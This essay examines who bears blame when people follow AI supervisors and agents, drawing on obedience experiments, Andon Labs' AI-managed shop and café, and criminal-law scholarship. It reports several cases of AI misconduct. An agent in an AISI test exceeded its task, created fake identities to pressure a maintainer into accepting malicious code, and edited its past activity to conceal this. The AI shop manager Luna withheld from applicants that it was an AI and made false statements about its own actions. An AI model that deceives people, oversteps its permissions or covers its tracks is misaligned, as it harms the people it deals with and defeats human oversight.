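Lanz, Briker and Gerpott compared human and AI supervisors in four online experiments with 1,701 participants in all. In the first three, participants played a personnel officer at a company that needed to cut pay. They read about Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant who earned $38,500 a year and was the single parent of a two-year-old, and proposed a pay cut of up to $5,000. A supervisor then told them that single parents are absent more often than other employees and that Jamie should therefore lose $4,151. Some participants had a human supervisor, Alex Davie, and others had an AI program called CompNet. In the story, both supervisors controlled the personnel officer's evaluations and promotions.

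Participants then gave a final figure, and the researchers calculated how far it had moved towards the supervisor's:

adherence = (final figure − first figure) / (instructed figure − first figure).

Someone who first proposed $1,151 and then settled on $2,051 would score 900/3,000, or 0.3. A score of 0 means the instruction changed nothing, and 1 means full compliance.

| Experiment | Participants | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
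|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 443 | 0.37 | 0.27 with emotions, 0.27 without |
| 3 | 447 | 0.42 if empathetic and far-sighted, 0.26 if not | 0.27 |
| 4 | 320 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The fourth experiment appeared to involve a real victim. Participants recommended a bonus of up to 100 cents for a partner, whom the researchers described as an unemployed single parent. The supervisor said that such parents are often tired or distracted and told participants to recommend 8 cents. They again followed the human more closely, although they believed that their partner would lose real money. (Afterwards, the researchers paid everyone the same bonus.)

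These differences are small, between 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations in the first, second and fourth experiments. At 0.29, a randomly chosen person with a human supervisor would score higher than a randomly chosen person with an AI supervisor only about 58 per cent of the time. The AI supervisor still moved people, on average, more than a quarter of the way towards an instruction to penalise someone for being a single parent.

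The researchers explain the gap by perceived mind, or how much people think a supervisor can plan, reason and feel. In the first experiment, participants thought the AI had less of a mind than the human, and those who saw more of a mind in their supervisor adhered more. The third experiment supports this explanation for humans, since participants followed a thoughtful, empathetic manager much more closely than one who lacked those qualities. The second experiment counts against it for AI, because describing the program as able to feel emotions and giving it a human voice made it seem to have more of a mind but did not increase adherence. The researchers suggest that people may also blame a more human-like machine more for a bad instruction, which would cancel out the gain. In the third experiment, participants may simply have trusted the empathetic manager's judgement more, perhaps because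 they assumed that such a person knew something about Jamie.

No participants received a harmless instruction, so the experiments also cannot show whether people objected to the AI's ethics or gave less weight to anything it told them. Three of the four experiments used imaginary employees, and all four tested a single instruction from a supervisor the participant had just met. People who take instructions from an AI agent day after day, such as the staff of Andon Market, may become more used to obeying it or more suspicious of it.

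### A harmless rule from ChatGPT

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested a rule that hurt only the person who followed it. Their 977 American participants saw 20 coins, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button, and participants kept whatever was left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so following it cost $1.20. Breaking it carried no penalty and affected nobody else. Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half read that another user of the survey platform had.

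Participants followed the rule at almost the same rate whether they thought it came from ChatGPT (64.27 per cent) or from a person (63.88 per cent). The study was precise enough to rule out a difference larger than about 6.7 percentage points.

Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale). Closeness did not significantly predict whether they followed the rule in the coin task. But when asked what they would do if they knew how many others followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it, participants who felt closer to the rule's author, human or machine, said they were more willing to comply.

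This result is compatible with Lanz, Briker and Gerpott's, because the two teams asked people to do different things. Waiting for a plus sign requires no trust in anyone's judgement, whereas cutting Jamie's pay by $4,151 makes sense only if the supervisor is right about single parents. People may therefore accept routine rules from an AI system as readily as from a person, but become a little more reluctant when its instructions involve harm or a questionable judgement. A proper test would need the same AI supervisor to give harmless instructions to some people and harmful ones to others. Human researchers also ran the coin task study, so participants may have been deferring to them regardless of who had supposedly written the rule.

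The practical risk for the distributor's clerk is that the system's instructions could change gradually. The clerk might follow a hundred harmless instructions about formats and deadlines before receiving one to write a misleading report. The shocks in Milgram's experiments also increased in small steps, and some psychologists think this helps explain why people found it so hard to stop.

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) found that people working for an AI manager put up with lower pay. The study used 382 workers in a version of the video game Minecraft. Accepting lower pay is different from helping to harm someone else, but workers who resent a manager less may also be slower to question its instructions.

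### Managers who supervise an AI employee

The clerk takes instructions from the AI system, while the director is supposed to check its work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people check less carefully when their company treats an AI agent as an employee. Of the 1,261 personnel and finance managers surveyed, 23 per cent said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

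In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to find errors in the same five documents. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. Managers also divided responsibility for the documents between themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

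Among the 813 managers in the final analysis, calling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference on average to any of the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, managers told the AI was an employee assigned about 9 percentage points less responsibility to themselves and 8 more to the AI than similar managers who thought they were checking a tool's work. Their accuracy score was about 16 per cent lower, and they were 44 per cent more likely to ask for another review, even though an unnecessary request could cost them money.

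Some accounts of the study omit this restriction. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises an article by several of the researchers, reports the effects without mentioning the subgroup, as does Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026). Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports the restriction correctly. It matters because the subgroup probably had only about 60 managers in each arm, and striking results in small subgroups often fail to replicate. However, managers in the same subgroup did not become careless when they thought a human employee had written the documents, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result.

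One manager told the researchers that when the company's AI agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. Wiles and her co-authors call the result an accountability wedge, a gap between whom people regard as responsible and whom anyone can hold responsible. A company that can discipline Alex for a careless budget has no useful way to discipline ALEX-3. If the distributor's director starts to think of the AI system as a colleague who answers for its own reports, the director may read them less carefully but will be just as responsible for signing them.

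### Whether obedience is an excuse

None of these experiments shows that people who obey are blameless. Twenty-five of Milgram's volunteers continued to 450 volts, but 15 others stopped under the same pressure. Refusing was hard and upsetting, and it could mean an awkward conversation, but nobody threatened those who refused with anything worse.

Someone could object that it is unfair to blame a person for doing what most people would have done. This is partly right, because a test that most people fail is probably difficult, and we usually blame people less for failing a difficult test. Anyone who shared the psychiatrists' expectations would have thought an obedient volunteer unusually cruel, and Milgram's results show that this would have been a mistake.

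But how much blame people deserve also depends on what made the test difficult. When somebody else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 volunteers continued to help, though they were under no greater threat than those who gave the shocks themselves. Most likely, they found it easier to think of the shocks as somebody else's doing. A situation that makes it easier to overlook one's part in a harm does not reduce that part. The same applies to the distributor's technician, who may find it easy to keep restoring the AI system's access because somebody else files the false reports.

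People can feel less responsible without being less responsible. Taking orders would excuse them if it kept them from realizing that they were hurting someone. Caspar's volunteers felt less guilt, but she does not claim that they failed to understand what they were doing. Many of Milgram's volunteers were visibly distressed, which suggests that they understood very well. The managers who assigned more responsibility to ALEX-3 were giving their opinion, which could be wrong.

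In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let observers punish people who had acted selfishly, some of them after receiving advice. Observers punished people less if an adviser had encouraged selfishness than if they had received no advice. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no difference to the punishment, although observers held people more responsible for following an AI. People therefore seem to treat bad advice as a partial excuse, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they should.

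People resist AI supervisors slightly more than human ones, but this doesn't show that the clerk has less excuse. An average difference that small reveals very little about one person. The clerk also risks a real job, whereas participants in the experiments risked almost nothing. When two fellow teachers refused, only 4 of Milgram's 40 volunteers continued to the maximum shock, but the clerk may have few colleagues, or none, who could refuse first if the AI system has replaced most of the company's staff.

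The experiments bear more directly on how much to blame whoever sets up the arrangement. Milgram's volunteers rarely chose to give severe shocks when they could set the voltage themselves, so most of the harm they were willing to do depended on the orders. The distributor's owners can easily learn that many people follow harmful instructions and are only slightly less likely to do so when the supervisor is an AI. If the owners rely only on the clerk to stop a false report, they have good reason to doubt that the clerk will refuse.

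## People who already take instructions from AI agents

The staff of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and games, have taken instructions from an AI agent since April 2026. The agent, Luna, is their manager and runs on one of Anthropic's Claude language models. By comparison, people in the experiments with AI supervisors took instructions from a program for a few minutes.

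Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, set up the shop. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. They say they don't want a chain of such shops, but they expect AI-run businesses to come anyway and would rather run the first one themselves "while monitoring every interaction". In mid-April the company also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona.

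The published accounts of the two businesses describe no grave crimes. The faults are mostly small and sometimes funny, but the staff are real people who take instructions from AI agents, whereas the drug distributor is invented.

### Who employs the staff and who decides

Legally, the shop's staff work for Andon Labs, not for Luna. Fortune (2026) reports that they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. In its launch post, the company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now."

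Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the shop opened, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. That week Luna had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff schedule. It referred broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". When asked whether it could fire people, it answered "technically yes". The post replied to sceptics who thought the shop was a stunt, so it may exaggerate Luna's independence.

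Other accounts give Andon Labs more control. Luna assigns tasks through Slack, but people at the company settle personnel matters, such as pay when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Petersson has said that the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

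The staff correct the agent too. Luna scheduled too few people for a busy weekend and changed the rota after the team discussed it. A clerk named Felix sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

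Mona, an AI agent, ordered 120 eggs for a café in Stockholm that had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account of the incident. According to that account, the baristas now display Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

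Staff find it harder to reverse a decision that they don't carry out themselves. Customers at Andon Market pay through Luna. When two visitors came in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not sell them a mug because nobody had authorised the staff to take payment. Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food over the summer because too much went to waste. The baristas could refuse to cook an egg, but they couldn't make Mona order food. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that in November a barista was still seeing hungry customers leave every lunchtime. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days.

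### Concealment, false statements and cameras

When Luna interviewed applicants, it did not always tell them that it was an AI unless they asked. Its stated reason was that disclosing this in a job advertisement would confuse candidates and put off good ones. One applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera seemed to be off, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

This is a very mild version of what the drug distributor's system does. Luna was hiring and left out that it was an AI, which might have made the posts harder to fill. The shop's staff bear no blame, since they were applicants at the time. Andon Labs is in a different position because it monitors every interaction. It either knew about the first such interviews or could have found out by reading the transcripts, and it could have told Luna to begin every later call by saying it was an AI.

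OECD's incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna has also made false statements about its own actions. A clerk who repeats one false claim from Luna in good faith is innocent, but a clerk who has seen several should read the packet before telling a customer that a snack contains no nuts.

Luna runs the shop partly through security cameras. The OECD entry lists both the false statements and the surveillance of workers as harms that have already happened, though the database does not express the OECD's official views, and human managers also use shop cameras. Luna could involve the staff by asking one of them to help with the surveillance. If a clerk followed Luna's instruction to leave a phone recording in the back room while two colleagues talked privately, the clerk could personally be committing a crime under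 California law.

### The dismissal of August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, the first firing by an AI boss that the company knew of. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The handbook Luna had written called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory, and the employee kept arriving late.

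*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card and bought them even after Luna had withdrawn its permission. On another occasion, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended.

People at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna at first recommended a formal warning and only later dismissal. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Luna changed its recommendation after further guidance from the company. A human team then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports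 that Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it.

So it is misleading to say that an AI fired someone. If a company asks its agent whether an employee is really the right fit, and asks again after the agent proposes a warning, it strongly hints at the answer it expects. Paula Vennells's email about remote access to Horizon also hinted at the answer she expected. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other AI models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict. That is some evidence that the employee's record justified the decision, but if the replays included the same prompts, the hint could also explain the verdicts.

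On the reported facts the dismissal looks fair, and Petersson thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner. But if the employee had been late because of hospital treatment and had told Luna, which then lost the message as it lost the handbook, Andon Labs would be responsible for the dismissal as the employer. Within the company, the reviewers would be more to blame than the person who told the employee, because a review is supposed to catch such mistakes and one conversation with the employee would have revealed this one. None of them could reasonably say that Luna had made the decision.

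### If Luna gave an unlawful instruction

Suppose a supplier recalls a scented candle because the glass can shatter when the candle burns. Luna, which has been instructed to make a profit, has 40 of them left. It messages a clerk to peel off the labels with the batch numbers and move the candles to the front of the shop. American law prohibits shops from selling recalled products.

If the clerk has seen the recall notice, the clerk has very little excuse. The clerk knows what the labels are for and removes them by hand. Luna's message gives no reason to think the glass is safe, and the pressure to obey is slight. Andon Labs pays the wages, its people review any dismissal, and the staff already ignore some of Luna's requests without getting into trouble. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called Luna "a damn near non-entity" and the job the easiest he had ever had. A clerk who obeyed would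 have less excuse than the drug distributor's clerk, who risks a livelihood by refusing, or someone an agent hires online for a single task, who has no employer to call.

If the notice went only to Luna's inbox, the clerk may be innocent. Luna might write that the labels spoil the look of the display, and a clerk who removes them for that reason has done nothing wrong. That changes if a customer brings in a broken jar and asks which batch it came from. The clerk should then take the remaining candles off the shelf and call Andon Labs. Asking Luna would not be enough, because Luna gave the reason that now looks false.

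Refusing would also achieve more at Andon Market than at the distributor. Luna cannot peel a label itself and has only a few employees to ask. If the first clerk says no and tells the others why, the plan may well end there. A clerk who refuses to touch the labels can also warn customers who buy the candles, whatever Luna has decided about the stock. Felix's remark that he is almost running the store counts against him here. In John Park's case, the Supreme Court cared more about an officer's actual power to prevent a violation than about his title. By the same reasoning, a clerk who is alone in a shop with a remote manager bears more responsibility than the job title suggests, at least morally. The legal doctrine would be more likely to apply to the founders.

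The staff's freedom to refuse depends on Andon Labs, not on Luna. In September 2026 the company announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses over to AI agents. An owner who uses it might let the agent fire staff without the owner's approval, and might never read a message from them. A clerk in that shop would have the same duty not to sell the candles, but would be more likely to lose the job for refusing and so would deserve less blame for giving in.

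### The maintainer who refused

A stranger outside any workplace has already had to decide whether to go along with a deceptive AI agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set agents a cyber security challenge and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

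In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it thought that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being watchful.

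Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish the challenge, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made this look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. AISI accepts that it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It cannot yet say when, or to what extent, the agent understood that the people were real. What the agent understood matters for judging it, but the code would have been just as dangerous to the project's users either way.

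The maintainer knew less than Luna's staff about who was asking. The staff know that their manager is an AI and which company is behind it, while the maintainer saw what appeared to be several people in agreement. In Milgram's experiments, volunteers found it much easier to stop when two fellow teachers refused to continue, and invented supporters may make refusing harder. But the maintainer could read the code and so didn't need to trust any of them. Luna's staff can inspect a candle themselves, but they can't check a recall notice that only Luna has received.

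The maintainer was also freer to refuse. The agent paid no wages and had no authority over the project, and its code would stay out unless the maintainer approved it, so the maintainer could stop it by doing nothing. Staff at Andon Market can stop Luna that way only when it needs them to do physical work. Luna can order a bad product or mislead an applicant over the phone without their help.

A maintainer who read the code carefully but missed a well-hidden flaw would not be complicit. One who approved it unread because three strangers seemed impatient would be negligent, since other people rely on that review, though an unpaid volunteer with hundreds of proposals to read deserves some sympathy. A maintainer who saw what the code did and approved it to end the argument would have knowingly helped to cause harm, and learning later that the people applying the pressure did not exist would not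 excuse that.

The refusal shows that an agent with a capable model and several false names can still fail because one person reads what they are asked to approve. We can't infer from one refusal how most maintainers would have behaved.

### Whether people and AI agents can form a blameworthy group

If Andon Market did sell the recalled candles, we could blame a clerk, two founders and a company. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, David Storrs-Fox asks whether we could also blame a group made up of both people and AI agents. The agenda of the Oxford workshop on AI and collective agency lists his talk on the same question for 3 July 2025.

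Like Pettit, Storrs-Fox holds that nobody can be culpable without some moral understanding, and that a company gets this understanding from its members. The company can keep it after AI agents take over some of their jobs, as long as some people remain. But Storrs-Fox argues that to be culpable for a particular act, the group must have been able to apply that understanding to the act. He thinks a group of people and AI agents can do this only if the people play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

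The dismissal at Andon Market probably meets this condition, because people prompted it, reviewed it and carried it out. If the dismissal had been wrong, the group as a whole could have been blameworthy. The first interview in which Luna hid that it was an AI is less clear, because Luna conducted the call alone. Once somebody at Andon Labs could read the transcript and change Luna's instructions, the group had a way to apply moral judgement to the next call. Storrs-Fox does not specify in this essay which human roles are enough, so his account doesn't settle the matter.

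A person's role in the process is appropriate only if it comes with enough time and information to say no. A reporter for SFGate who visited the shop complained that Luna still needs people to "rubber stamp" its decisions. A reviewer who approves everything unread takes part in the act without applying any judgement to it. The same is true of the distributor's director with 400 documents a day to sign.

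Storrs-Fox argues that we need to blame the group even when we can blame its people, because the individuals' shares of the blame may add up to too little. Pettit made much the same argument about the Herald of Free Enterprise. Storrs-Fox's example is the British scandal in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products.

We also can't always blame the group's human members as a smaller group. The left-handed employees of a company are not a group agent, because they have no shared goals and do nothing together apart from their work for the company. Storrs-Fox argues that it is hard to see how replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents would turn the left-handed ones into a group agent.

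This description fits Luna's clerks, whose work Luna coordinates, but not Andon Labs. The company was testing AI systems and making plans well before Luna ran a shop. It can apologise, pay compensation and rewrite Luna's instructions. If something wrong were done at Andon Market, blaming the company would achieve nearly everything that blaming the mixed group could.

The drug distributor is a better example for Storrs-Fox. Its clerk, technician and director may deal with one another almost entirely through the AI system, while the owners only collect the profits. If the system falsifies a report and files it with no person involved, then on his account the mixed group is not culpable for that report. Awkwardly, this means that owners could make their company less blameworthy by removing people from its decisions.

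Storrs-Fox sees this danger and wants regulators and company leaders to make sure people are in the right places. He also thinks mixed groups could help close responsibility gaps, because an AI agent's act would then count as the act of a group that we can hold responsible. He would therefore often require AI agents to act only as members of such groups, as far as possible.

That would be worth having, but even without it the owners can be blamed individually for removing the people. The clerk's share of the blame does not depend on the group's either. A clerk who refuses to peel off the labels, warns the customers and calls Andon Labs has done nothing wrong, despite still belonging to the group that sold the candles.

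## Where the corporate comparison fails

A clerk at Andon Market is part of the company that employs them, but not part of Luna, the AI agent that gives them instructions. A court could order the company to compensate a customer cut by a shattered candle, but Luna has no legal existence and no money of its own. Because the people who serve an AI system are not part of it, there are fewer grounds for blaming them. But because no court can punish the system, they may be the only people a prosecutor can charge.

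### Members and outside helpers

The philosopher Stephanie Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, holds that members are literally the material parts of an organisation, as an engine and wheels are parts of a motorcycle. An organisation in her sense has many people filling roles in a structure, with a division of labour, rules, lines of command and a collective decision procedure. She compares the structure to a recipe, which has places for onion and garlic. The dish exists only when real onion and garlic fill those places as the recipe describes, and an organisation exists only when enough people fill its roles.

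Not everyone who deals with an organisation is part of it. Some lawyers and economists see a company as a network of contracts that includes its suppliers and customers. Collins thinks this view is too broad, because a supplier's actions should not count as the company's.

People who help an AI system are more like its suppliers than its members. The drug distributor's system consists of a model and the programs and computers it runs on. The technician who keeps it working is no more part of it than a surgeon is part of a patient. On Collins's account, no organisation would be left if everyone resigned from a company, but the AI system would still be the same system if the clerk, the technician and the director all resigned, although it could do less.

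The three are still members of the distributor, and whatever they owe as members they owe because of the company. The difference matters more for people whom an AI agent hires online. Suppose an agent hires 50 strangers, gives each a task, sets rules and tells some of them to check the others' work. That arrangement has most of what Collins's definition requires. But the agent alone decides what everyone does, so the 50 people take part in no collective procedure, and it is doubtful that they form an organisation. (Storrs-Fox's mixed groups also need people who play a real part in what the group does.)

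### What membership adds to blame

Membership can make people answerable for things they did not do. A finance director who overhears a colleague's plan to ship contaminated eggs has to step in, on one account because the company is hers. Collins thinks an organisation that owes reparations can fairly pass some of the cost on to its members, including some who did nothing wrong. In her view, each member's share should depend on how far they are implicated in the wrong, and some wrongs implicate only a few members.

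One of Collins's main examples is an Australian inquiry that reported in 2019 that the country's biggest banks had forged signatures, lied to customers and charged fees for services they never provided, sometimes to people who had died. A cashier who knew nothing about this and an adviser who forged signatures are both parts of the bank, but on Collins's approach the adviser should bear much more of the cost.

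Someone who merely does a job for an AI agent has no such share. If the agent cheats a thousand customers, a courier who made one honest delivery for it owes those customers nothing. The courier also has no general duty to find out what else the agent is doing.

But complicity has never depended on belonging to the organisation that commits the wrong. Tesch & Stabenow was an outside supplier to the SS, and the Hamburg court still sentenced its owner to death for what he knowingly supplied. Lepora and Goodin's formula does not include membership. A courier who knows that a parcel contains stolen pension cheques is equally to blame whether the sender is an employer, a stranger or an AI agent.

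Collins also argues that many of an organisation's moral failings lie in its attitudes and character rather than in particular decisions. Staff can help make a bank greedy through what they praise and tolerate. The distributor's clerk did not help create the AI system's readiness to hide bad news. That readiness came from its training and its sales target, so the blame for it belongs to the people who built the system and set the target.

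Members have an advantage over outside helpers because they can sometimes change the organisation's judgements. A company forms its judgements from those of its members, so if the clerk persuades the director and the owners that hiding the collapses is wrong, the company's view has changed. The clerk can also raise the objection with the AI system, and may get a polite reply, but nothing guarantees that the clerk's moral judgement will influence the system's next decision.

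This weakens a common justification for staying. An employee who stays at a dishonest company to reform it from inside may be right to do so, at least for a while, but someone who keeps working for a dishonest AI system in the hope of persuading it to change has a much weaker reason. The technician might have a good reason to stay, because they can change what the system has access to.

### Who performs the act

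Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, denies that companies are morally responsible for what they do. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he argues that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out through movements under their direct control. Because a company has no body, every act we credit to it is the act of some employee who could have refused, so he thinks the responsibility belongs to the employees. Vikram Bhargava and Velasquez later discussed the comparison between companies and machines in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019).

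Velasquez objects to blaming companies because they act only through people. His objection has less force against an AI system, which does some things without a person carrying them out. When the distributor's system deletes a patient's collapse from a report, no employee makes the change. There are still other reasons to doubt that the system is responsible, since it may not understand that the deletion is wrong.

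Philip Pettit's argument for blaming companies also transfers badly to AI systems, because it relies on a company's members to supply moral judgement, and an AI system has no members. Deciding whether companies can be responsible therefore doesn't settle whether AI systems can be.

Velasquez's principle applies more clearly to the clerk. The clerk personally filed the report and could have refused, so the filing is the clerk's act, just as it would be under a human manager. The deletion is not the clerk's act, because the system had already made it. In an ordinary company, another employee would have had to make that deletion and would share the blame. The clerk should not take on that employee's share merely because no employee made the deletion here.

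### Why helping usually needs somebody else's offence

A helper may escape conviction when the person helped has committed no offence, as in the English case *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940). A bus driver who could not see behind him reversed on his conductor's signal and hit two pedestrians. The magistrates acquitted the driver of careless driving because he had reasonably relied on the signal, but convicted the conductor of helping him to drive carelessly. A higher court quashed the conductor's conviction because there had been no careless driving for him to help with.

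The distributor's technician could make the same argument. As Krook explains, the law treats an AI system as software or property, so the system has committed no offence and the technician cannot have been its accomplice.

English courts have avoided this problem when an innocent person has at least performed the forbidden act. In *R v Millward* (1994), an employer sent an employee onto the road in a tractor with a defective towing hitch. The trailer broke loose and killed a passenger in a car. The jury acquitted the driver, who knew nothing of the defect, but the Court of Appeal upheld the employer's conviction for bringing about the offence.

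The doctrine of innocent agency goes further and treats the person behind the act as the one who committed it. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Krook quotes, described the person who physically carries it out as a "puppet". If an owner has an unsuspecting clerk file a report that the owner knows is false, the owner has committed the offence through the clerk. If the owner uses a computer program instead, the prosecution hardly needs the doctrine, because the owner has committed the offence directly, just as someone who poisons a person with a machine on a timer has.

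In all these cases, the person with the guilty knowledge set the act in motion, but the distributor's technician did not. The technician restores the system's access, the system alters the report, and a clerk who suspects nothing files it. To use innocent agency, a prosecutor would have to argue that the technician acted through the clerk, even though the technician never asked the clerk to do anything.

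Other laws may apply to the technician. A US federal statute punishes as a principal anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if that person had done it. Those words fit someone who wants the false report filed better than someone who only wants to complete a maintenance request. In England, under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person who assists an offence they believe will happen can be guilty even if nobody commits it. Parliament had human offenders in mind, and it is uncertain how a court would apply the Act to someone who helps software.

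Prosecutors could also name the company as the principal, but this often raises the same problem. An American company is generally guilty through a guilty employee. If the technician was the only person at the distributor who knew, the company has no separate guilt for the technician to share. Australian law is similar. Collins points out that even its rule on corporate culture, which prosecutors have rarely used, usually requires wrongdoing by some individual. But some offences, such as shipping misbranded drugs, need no guilty mind. A company can commit those without a guilty employee, and someone who knowingly helps can then be an accomplice.

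The lack of a principal offender does not protect a clerk who knowingly submits a false report, because submitting it is the clerk's own offence. The technician therefore has more legal protection than the clerk, even if both know the same thing and the technician's help is more important. There is no good moral reason for this difference.

The gap also depends on whether the AI system commits the crime or helps a person commit it. In 2021, a young Englishman named Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he said that he meant to kill the Queen, it called the plan "very wise". He was carrying a crossbow when guards arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. In Krook's view, a human friend who had said these things would probably have been an accomplice, but Chail had no human accomplice. Although he never reached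 the Queen, the court could sentence him for the steps he had taken himself towards killing her. Someone who commits a crime at an AI system's suggestion can likewise be punished for their own acts, but has no human adviser to share the blame.

### Krook's twenty combinations

Krook works through five scenarios in which an AI agent hires people and a crime results. In each, he asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired person would be liable, mainly under English law.

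| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a lawful request | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user wants a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
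| Several agents work together | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

By his count, one of the 20 combinations produces clear liability, ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine produce none. He concludes that the criminal law has a serious gap.

The figure of nine makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent, counted once in each scenario, and its immunity leaves a crime unpunished only if everyone else escapes too. Reading the table row by row is more useful. In the top row, the pyramid scheme, only the hired people can be liable, and only if they knew what was going on.

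The agent may be able to keep the people who serve it from knowing its purpose. Krook describes an agent that divides an attack on a sports event into errands, such as hiring storage space and buying tickets. Each errand is lawful, and nobody who does just one could guess the purpose. A human gang leader can do the same, but knows the plan and can go to prison for it.

In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), from which Krook takes the English rule, Lord Goddard held that an accomplice must at least know the essential facts that make up the offence. A builder had secretly charged a house buyer more than the law allowed, and prosecutors accused his three solicitors of helping him. Two of the solicitors had not known of the extra payment and were not guilty. The third had learned of it before the sale was complete and carried on, and his belief that it was lawful was no defence. A courier who discovers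 halfway through a job what the agent is really doing is in much the same position as the third solicitor.

For cases where someone suspects that an agent may go on to do something worse, Krook relies on an older rule under which people who joined in one crime could be liable for another they foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016) and held that foresight is only evidence of an intention to help. So if someone knowingly helps an agent send fake product reviews and foresees that it might also steal passwords, that foresight does not by itself make them an accomplice to the theft.

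The third scenario may be the most dangerous for the people who do the work. If the user has hidden behind a false identity, the workers are the only humans the police can find, and Krook warns that investigators would have a strong incentive to hold them responsible somehow. The user's absence does not make the workers more blameworthy. Companies are usually easier to trace, because they have registered offices, directors and bank accounts.

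### Krook's proposals for replacing the principal

To extend developers' liability, Krook borrows an Australian idea, systems intentionality, under which a company's procedures and practices can reveal its state of mind. A developer that released an agent without testing it might then count as reckless, even if no individual there was reckless. He would also add strict liability where agents cause large-scale harm to society, which he compares to the rules for chemical manufacturers whose waste escapes.

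These proposals would also affect employees. If a company could be guilty because of its own practices, prosecutors would again have a principal, and a technician who knowingly kept a dangerous system running could be the company's accomplice, though a technician who didn't know about the danger still could not.

Krook proposes holding users and the people whom agents hire strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. He also expects that courts may come to demand reasonable care from anyone who works for an agent. Accepting a huge transfer of money from an agent without checking what it was for, for example, would be careless.

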